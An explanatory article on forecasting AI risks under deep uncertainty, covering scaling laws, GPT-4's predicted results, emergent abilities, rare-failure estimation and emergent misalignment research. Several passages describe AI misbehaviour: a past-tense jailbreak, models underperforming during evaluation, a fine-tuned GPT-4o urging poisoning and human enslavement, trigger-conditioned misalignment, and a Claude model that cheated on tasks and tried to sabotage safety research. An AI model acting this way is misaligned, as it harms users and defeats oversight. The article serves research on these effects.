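# Forecasting AI risks and benefits without knowing how AI systems work inside

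## What deep uncertainty is, and where ignorance of AI systems enters a forecast

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how they will act, and what good or harm will follow. Companies use these forecasts to plan new models and decide whether to release them, and governments use them to write rules for harms that have not yet happened. The developers of the most capable systems can describe in detail how they built them but cannot explain what the systems have learned. How much this gap in knowledge weakens a forecast depends a good deal on what the forecast is about.

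### How training sets a model's weights

Today's leading models are neural networks: layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and corrects them over and over. A language model takes in a stretch of text and produces a guess at the next word. The training software measures the error of the guess (the "loss"), works out for every weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the error smaller, and shifts each one accordingly:

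new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how the loss changes as that weight changes. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In the first phase, pre-training, developers repeat this step for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then adjust the same weights further in post-training, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't.

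Developers choose the network's design, the data, the training objective and the update rule, and they can record every weight at every step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nothing about the process is hidden. It argues that the obstacle is complexity, because the ingredients interact in ways that no unified theory yet explains. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the process to gardening and quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener's choice of species, light and trellis determines roughly where the plant will grow, but not its exact shape.

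Developers lack an account of the model internals, meaning the learned weights and the computations these carry out. They also lack a theory of the learning dynamics, meaning how and why abilities and behaviour change during training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, explains that developers therefore cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model. Researchers also often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, because the network spreads information across many units at once. Asking the model does not solve the problem. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, described to Fortune (2025) a case in which a model's output stated that it had run a calculation, but the team found no sign of one using interpretability tools. Interpretability research tries to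 explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals, and Simon and colleagues still describe it as largely qualitative.

The training objective also makes forecasting harder, because it captures only part of what developers want. Predicting the next word overlaps with being accurate and helpful, but nobody can tell from the objective how a model will act where these goals diverge. Tests before release are an imperfect guide, because models can behave or perform differently in use. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

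### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by where they come from. Some follow from general principles, as with a fair die. Others come from records, as when an insurer counts how many buildings of a certain kind burn down each year. The rest are estimates, as when a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory weighs what can be measured and then makes a judgement. The manufacturer may express that judgement as a fraction, such as "two chances in three", which looks like the insurer's figure but isn't based on a set of sufficiently similar cases. Knight reserved "risk" for cases where the spread of outcomes across a group of instances is known, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group.

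People who cite Knight's distinction against numerical forecasts tend to leave out two of his qualifications. He thought the difference was one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique and anyone can form a class of cases by loosening the standard of similarity. He also conceded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated decision. An insurer gains from knowing the true rate because losses and gains even out over thousands of policies, which can't happen with a single decision.

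Deep uncertainty is a later and wider idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of these:

- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
- the probabilities to attach to the key variables in that model;
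- how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight's uncertainty corresponds roughly to the middle item in the definition, but the other two matter at least as much for AI. Economists who share every statistic on adoption may still disagree about how adoption leads to growth, and legislators who share a forecast may disagree about how much danger the convenience justifies. Disagreement alone meets the definition, even if each party feels quite sure.

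Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), in *Deep uncertainty*, divide uncertainty into five levels. At level one, the future is clear enough that small adjustments to a single forecast will do. At level two, analysts can give alternatives with probabilities, and at level three they can only rank them from more to less likely. At level four, they can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, and at level five they know only that they do not know. The last two levels count as deep uncertainty. The scale is useful because questions about a single technology can fall at different levels. The average error of the next model in a familiar series may be at level two, while the model's effect on employment is at level four. Walker and colleagues also warn that new knowledge can increase uncertainty by revealing that a process is more complicated than people had thought. Better interpretability could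 well increase uncertainty in this way for a time.

### From inputs to effects on society

To predict, for example, that AI-assisted hacking will do twice as much damage three years from now as it does today, a forecaster has to reason through five linked stages: the inputs to AI development, the abilities that result, the behaviour of the finished system, how people use it, and the effects on society.

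Inputs are money, chips, electricity, data and research effort. They depend on investors, suppliers and governments, and a forecaster can follow them without knowing how models work inside. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Export controls or a power shortage could break that trend, while a discovery about how networks represent knowledge would affect it only indirectly.

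Ignorance of learning dynamics enters the forecast at the step from inputs to abilities. More computing power has on the whole produced better models, but nobody can derive from theory which skills a given amount will produce. The hacking forecast depends on whether the next models will find software flaws that current ones miss. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues report, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That result shows what one system could do on one set of programs, but the forecaster still has to guess what its successor will be able to do.

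The next link, from abilities to behaviour, depends most directly on internals. Abilities are what a system can do when someone draws out its best performance, while behaviour is what it tends to do, including what it refuses. A model that can write an attack program may refuse to, but it is hard to know beforehand whether the refusal will hold. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Behaviour that a model might show only outside tests is even harder to predict, since Bengio and colleagues note experiments in which models underperformed while being evaluated.

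After that, the outcome depends on people and institutions. The same models are available in much of the world, yet in early 2026 more than half the population used AI in some countries and probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The models' weights cannot explain that difference, but income, language, internet access and employers' habits can. Criminal use also depends on whether criminals decide a tool is worth the effort. The final step, from use to effects, depends on how everyone else responds. If defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws, more hacking ability may lead to less damage, but whether attackers or defenders gain more is still an open question. Similarly, economists who agree on what AI can do disagree on whether new jobs will make up for lost ones.

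Ignorance about each link compounds over the whole forecast. If the forecast comes true only when all four links hold, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the forecast has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the forecaster can say only that each link's probability lies between 60% and 90%, the result ranges from 13% to 66%. If a breakthrough in interpretability then fixed the two technical links at exactly 80%, the range would shrink to between 23% and 52%. That is a real gain, but it leaves most of the argument about hackers and defenders unsettled. These figures are invented, and real links are less tidy because effects feed back into inputs. For example, profits pay for more chips, and AI systems may speed up AI research. The example still gives a fair idea of how far understanding the inside of AI systems would improve a forecast about society.

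Outsiders also lack information that developers already have. Developers know what data they used and how their models did in internal tests, and the leading companies have stronger systems in-house than the public can use. Disclosure would give outsiders this information, but it could not give them an explanation of the models' internals, because the companies don't have one.

### Whether a forecast needs a causal model

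Amodei argues that because developers do not understand the internals of AI systems, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. His argument assumes that a pattern in past data holds only while the conditions that produced it hold, and that a forecaster without a causal model cannot tell which conditions those are. For example, until about 2025 most AI progress came from making models larger and using more data and computing power in initial training. Since then, Bengio and colleagues report, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A curve fitted to model size alone leaves out these newer sources of progress.

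Those on the other side point out that people used regularities to predict well long before they could explain them. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, and Simon and colleagues class them with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. Kepler's laws predicted the planets' positions well decades before Newton explained why. But the comparison supports both sides, because Kepler's laws don't describe how one planet's pull disturbs another's orbit, and Newton's theory was needed for that. Scaling laws are at Kepler's stage, in that as of April 2026 no theory could reliably derive, in realistic settings, the exponents that set how fast error falls.

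A related reply is that society rarely insists on seeing inside the things it relies on. Some experts told Fortune that human minds are inscrutable too, yet people depend on one another constantly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in VentureBeat against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. In his view, what counts is whether the system performs reliably in real conditions. This argument is persuasive for a system with a long record on a stable task. It is weaker for a new model, which has no such record when a company must decide whether to release it, and the evaluation gap makes test results an imperfect substitute. The comparison with people has the same weakness. Employers cannot see into an applicant's mind, but they can draw on experience with many earlier applicants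 who had the same kind of mind.

The sharpest quarrel is over events that have no precedent at all. Arvind Narayanan, also of Princeton, and Kapoor argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by reporting a subjective degree of belief. For human extinction through AI, they say, the first fails because no suitable class of past cases exists. They do not mind such forecasts as an academic exercise or as help for private decisions. Their objection is to basing public policy on them. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for long-range, rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy as well. (Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform,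 and says so at the outset.)

That reply relies on an old view of probability, under which anyone can give a probability for anything, however little they know about it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes a subjective probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something on the evidence. The framework requires only that the person's beliefs be consistent with one another, not that they match any frequency in the world.

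A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Knight imagined an urn of red and black balls. A man who knows only that both colours are present must bet as if the chances were even. Someone who had counted equal numbers of each would also say 50%, but with much better grounds. A minister who hears "50%" from an adviser cannot tell which kind of estimate it is. Giving a range helps, as does asking what evidence would change the estimate. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, finds little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk and urges analysts to express uncertainty in other ways alongside probabilities.

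Doing without probabilities also has drawbacks. Cost-benefit analysis needs them, as the course notes *Deep Uncertainty* point out in connection with climate policy. The main alternative, which Lempert and colleagues propose, is to look for plans that do tolerably well across many possible futures. But the results depend on which futures the analyst includes, and choosing them is much like assigning unstated probabilities. On balance, stating probabilities seems better, provided the forecaster also says what they are based on, because unstated probabilities are no more reliable and are harder to criticise.

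Forecasters who lack a trusted model can use two main methods. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. Scenario analysis describes several plausible futures to test plans against them, often without estimating how likely each one is.

### Scoring a forecast

One clear advantage of stating a number is that others can check it. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. The first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25. If it hadn't happened, the first would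 have scored 0.0025 and the second 0.25 again.

The squaring rewards honesty. If events of some kind really occur at a rate q, a forecaster who always says p will on average score

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so nobody gains on average by shading an estimate up or down. The second term reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. The formula also shows that one bad result proves little. Where events occur 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.0475 and one who says 50% averages 0.25, but one time in twenty the better forecaster will score much worse. The 5% forecast does better on average than the 50% forecast as long as the true rate is below 27.5%.

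A Brier score is therefore informative only over many questions, and for AI this brings back the problem of grouping cases. There is no set of a hundred AI catastrophes to average over, but one can average over a hundred different questions that the same person has answered and treat the result as evidence about that person's judgement. Knight had already noticed that when situations are too different to form a class, the decisions of one forecaster may form one. This approach works to the extent that skill carries over from questions that settle within months to those that may take decades, and from familiar subjects to machines whose workings nobody understands.

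## Predicting a model before it is trained: the GPT-4 forecasts

In March 2023 OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and described how it had forecast some of the model's results using much smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that developers cannot tune such a large training run by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behave predictably at every scale. The forecasts are a good test of how much people can predict about a model without explaining how it works, because making them did not require knowing what the small models had learned.

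### The scaling law for GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The scaling law has three unknown constants:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss, and C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. OpenAI measured C in units of GPT-4's own compute, so C = 1 for GPT-4. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute a developer added, because text can't be fully predicted. The term aC^b is the part of the loss that shrinks as compute increases. It equals a at C = 1, and the negative exponent b determines how fast it shrinks.

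OpenAI chose the constants that best fit the measured losses of small models it had trained by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then read the forecast for GPT-4 off the curve at C = 1. In an invented example, if c is 1, b is −0.1 and a model at C = 0.0001 has a loss of 1.50, the removable part of that loss is 0.50. Multiplying compute by 10,000 multiplies the removable part by 10,000^−0.1, or about 0.40, which reduces it to 0.20 and gives a forecast loss of 1.20. This method works only if the same constants hold from the small models up to GPT-4, and OpenAI had no theory to guarantee that they would.

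The forecast of GPT-4's final loss held. OpenAI made it shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the scaling law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and its chart shows GPT-4 on the extrapolated curve, but it did not give a figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size, design, data and training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise.

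### Coding problems and "hindsight neglect"

A loss of 1.20 means little to someone deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in the language Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that produce a working program, and for a chosen set of problems P the forecast used the formula

−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

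Here E_P is the average over the problems in P, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Suppose, for example, that k is 0.2 and that a model at C = 0.001 has a geometric mean pass rate of 10% (the mean is geometric because the formula averages logarithms). The left-hand side is then 2.30. A thousandfold increase in compute divides it by about 4, to 0.58, which corresponds to a pass rate of 56%.

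OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to chart, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The exclusions matter more than that miss. OpenAI included only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a zero pass rate has no finite logarithm and very low rates take too many attempts to measure. The forecast therefore covered only how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that small models could already solve occasionally.

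OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. Accuracy on a task called "hindsight neglect" had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse, and it tests whether a model can judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. Suppose someone accepts a bet with a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The bet was still a mistake, since it loses about $819 on average, but a model that judges by the outcome will approve of it. OpenAI offered GPT-4's result as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs.

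### Why average error does not predict particular abilities

The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and any one skill affects only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. The model's average loss then falls by 0.00029, far too little to notice on the curve, so the loss forecast can be right to two decimal places whether or not the model has learned to add.

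*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), published the year before GPT-4 appeared, collected dozens of cases in which a skill seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Wei and colleagues expected better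 data to lower these thresholds.

Developers can misread why a model fails. Given a single example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault and suggested trying a different kind of network. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance.

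### The reply that the jumps come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, its chance of getting full marks is roughly p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

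| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy per token slightly less than doubles, but the exact-match score rises about 600-fold. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91% chance of scoring zero and so appearing to have no ability. The calculation wrongly treats tokens as independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

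Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, the jump became a smooth slope. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claims of emergence came, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also trained image-recognition networks that improved gradually, and produced a curve that looked like emergence by scoring them only on whether they classified every image in a group correctly.

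The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI's coding forecast worked. If the pass rate is p^L, then −log(pass rate) equals L × (−log p), which falls as smoothly as the loss per token does. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of pass rates, and this kind of jump largely disappears on that measure.

### What the reply leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models cannot have any. Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation and thought it was at best a partial one. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not predict from this the size at which scores would start to rise.

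In many practical cases, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program to break into a computer either runs or fails, and it helps the defender little to know that last year's model got 80% of the tokens right. A smooth measure is useful for forecasting if someone also works out how to use it to predict the result people care about.

Multiplying probabilities cannot explain the jumps on multiple-choice tests where the answer is a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting scores on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to the wrong options. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.35, it gains a mark if the most likely wrong option is at 0.32, but not if that option has risen to 0.40. A forecaster therefore has to predict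 how the probability of every option will change, not just that of the correct one.

Smooth metrics can also mislead in the other direction. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. On a four-option test where each option is right equally often, a model that always puts 0.7 on the first option and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02. A model that always puts 0.25 on every option averages a better score, 0.75, although neither model has used the question. The paper argues that the right measure is how well a model tells correct options from incorrect ones, and that on such a measure some abilities still appear only once the training loss falls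 below a threshold.

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden change but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. They do not yet know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism, and only work on model internals is likely to settle the question.

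What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once users prompted them to work step by step. No one could have predicted that improvement from a curve relating scores to model size, because it came from the prompt. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

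### Forecasting scores from other models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied scaling without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

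The team fitted curves to the results of 47 weaker models and tested the curves on 30 stronger ones. Performance on several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve, steep enough to look like a jump when the graph shows only a few models. The team used a similar method to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts matched the results well.

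These results are impressive, but OpenAI faced a harder problem. The formula uses a model's scores on standard tests to predict its score on another test, so someone must first have the model and test it. Forecasting a model that does not exist yet also requires knowing how efficiently its family turns compute into ability, which nobody knows for a new family. The method also needed some models that already scored slightly above chance.

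*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which every available model still does no better than chance. It uses fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and training on more examples lowers that scale further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on different amounts of data. They measured how the scale at which success begins changed with the amount of data, then extended the trend back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

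Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 of the true one in training loss. They could predict emergence on MMLU with 4.3 times less compute than it took, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 3.9 times less. On two language tests, they could do so with only 1.9 and 2.3 times less. They acknowledged that this fell far short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's coding forecast, which dealt with skills that small models already had.

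They also could not explain why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It might speed up a change that would have happened in the model anyway, or bring out an ability the model already had. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because in the second case a model that fails a test may be able to pass it after a little more training.

### How often the trends hold

Many abilities do not scale as predictably as those above. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple function of the loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

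Small choices by the researchers could reverse a result. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues changed that text from ordinary web pages to computer code, the training data that had looked better for a reading test looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and the trends differed on three. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in the other's.

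The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and one family of formulas, so it is not the share of all AI abilities that anyone can predict. Some of the failures may also have ordinary causes. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing because the models were too alike, and it appeared across a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues allowed that better methods might overcome these problems, as they did for training neural networks, which used to be notoriously difficult. They advised checking that a trend exists for a particular task and set-up before relying on it.

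Methods have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. However, the forecaster now relies on a second network whose workings are as hard to explain as those of the first. The method also needs results from early in training, so it is more useful for a run in progress than for one that has not begun.

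*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) also deals with runs in progress, and tries to predict when in training an ability will appear. Its main advance is in how it scores the forecasts. Earlier studies looked for warning signs in runs where the ability eventually appeared, so they could not measure false alarms. This one added 18 runs in which the researchers had made the ability impossible, by removing the necessary data or altering the network, and the system raised no false alarms on them. With only 18 such runs, though, a true false-alarm rate as high as 15% would still be compatible with that result.

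### Giving small models hints

The most striking recent progress is on the problem that limited the GPT-4 forecast, that of tasks on which small models score almost nothing. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by degrees. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden, or they let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each choice of word. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints increase, even in models that fail completely without help. A bigger hint also has much the same effect as a bigger model. In its simplest form, the law is

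accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is training compute, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the three β's are constants to fit. If β₂ is three times β₁ and the logarithm is to base 10, one unit of help is worth a thousandfold increase in compute. The researchers fit the law to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of the model they want to predict.

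In their best test, they used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast came within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, including competition mathematics, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method can fail badly when it has very little data. From two small models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that a larger one would score close to 100% on competition problems. The larger model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

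In two years, the reach of forecasts for near-zero skills grew from about fourfold to a thousandfold, at least on one series of models. That series is the only one of the five families that its makers designed for studying scale. The forecasts were also sensitive to chance. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a single training run at most sizes instead of averaging several, the mean error in the series rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. They were also predicting models that already existed, which is a weaker test than OpenAI's, because OpenAI committed to its forecasts before it knew the results.

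A more serious limit is that hints require a worked solution, so someone must already know how to do the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to find problems that have clear, verified solutions and are still difficult for the best models. They suggest that for longer tasks, a hint could be the first steps of a successful attempt, but they have not yet tried this on safety tests. Forecasts of the length of task that AI agents can complete instead extend a trend over time.

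### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers also need to predict what a finished model will do when millions of people use it. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but the chance that it happens at least once in a million requests is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred.

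A request that the model refuses may still have a small chance of succeeding on another try. For each test request, Jones and colleagues estimate p, the probability that it produces the harmful output, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that the highest score among n requests should rise in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

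They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, mostly using specific phrases or keywords as a stand-in for useful instructions. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest request, 72% were that close across all sample sizes. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Erring toward overestimates is useful because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin when the harm is serious.

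The forecasts also assume that real users will send the same mix of requests as the testers did, and that attackers do not adapt when an attempt fails. Measuring p by plain repetition can take an enormous number of tries. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), presents a method that needs fewer. It steers the model towards harmful answers so that they turn up more often, then corrects for how much the steering raised their probability. With fewer tries per request, testers can check more requests, but they still have to decide which behaviour to look for, and fine-tuning can produce behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

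## A surprising result of fine-tuning: emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after brief extra training on insecure computer code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intended aims. "Emergent" here does not refer to abrupt gains in ability with scale. The result surprised the researchers even though they knew every example they had added to the model's training.

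### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and Evans found the effect by accident while their nonprofit, Truthful AI, was studying whether language models can describe their own habits. For that project, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Each example paired a routine request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. When the researchers asked for ratings out of 100, the model gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. The alignment score made them curious. The model refused to supply a recipe for napalm, but it responded to a complaint about a husband by suggesting muffins laced with antifreeze. In answer to other harmless questions, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

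The fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave mostly normal answers. On eight questions the team had selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, but on 48 preregistered questions the figure was about 6%, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. The lower figure is the safer guide, since hand-picked questions can exaggerate an effect. Later teams produced a stronger effect in models trained on bad medical or financial advice, which gave malicious answers about 40% of the time.

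Betley's team varied the training data to isolate the cause. Evans describes several of the controls in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from the time, covers others.

| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaws undisclosed | Broad misalignment |
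| Secure code for similar requests | None |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Mostly disappears |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misalignment only when the trigger appears |
| Lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Some misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests ("jailbroken" models) | Far fewer malicious answers than with insecure code |

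The security-class control is the most informative because its code was just as flawed and only the stated purpose differed. Flawed code alone does not have the same effect, so something about deceiving an unsuspecting user seems to matter.

The set-up was artificial, but Evans told 80,000 Hours about two more realistic cases at Anthropic. In one, researchers put a Claude model through something close to the company's usual training on coding tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding and tried to sabotage safety research. In the other, Anthropic trained models to answer every request so that it could measure their dangerous abilities. These models also had some malicious tendencies, which the company had not intended and did not notice at first.

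### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, the team tested whether others could have predicted the result by giving researchers who did not know it a long list of possible experimental findings, including the real ones, and asking how surprising each would be. According to Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, describe the survey as pre-registered and conclude that the experts failed to predict the effect. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

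Ratings of surprise are weaker evidence than probabilities, because nobody can compute a Brier score from them and a very specific finding may look surprising on any list. The survey still helps guard against hindsight bias, since many people on social media called the result obvious after seeing it. Colin Fraser, a commentator who admitted to being surprised, had more or less predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He was right, but his prediction would not have helped a developer decide what to test for. Another commentator would have expected the model to become less capable in general and to volunteer to hack things when asked about code. That forecast seems sensible, but it missed the main effect.

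### Why knowing the data was not enough

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the new examples, and many different sets of weights would do so about equally well. Some would make the model malicious only when writing code, and others would make it malicious in general. The 6,000 examples are consistent with both outcomes, so reading them could not show which one training would produce. That depended on GPT-4o's internals and learning dynamics, meaning what it had already learned and which changes training makes most easily.

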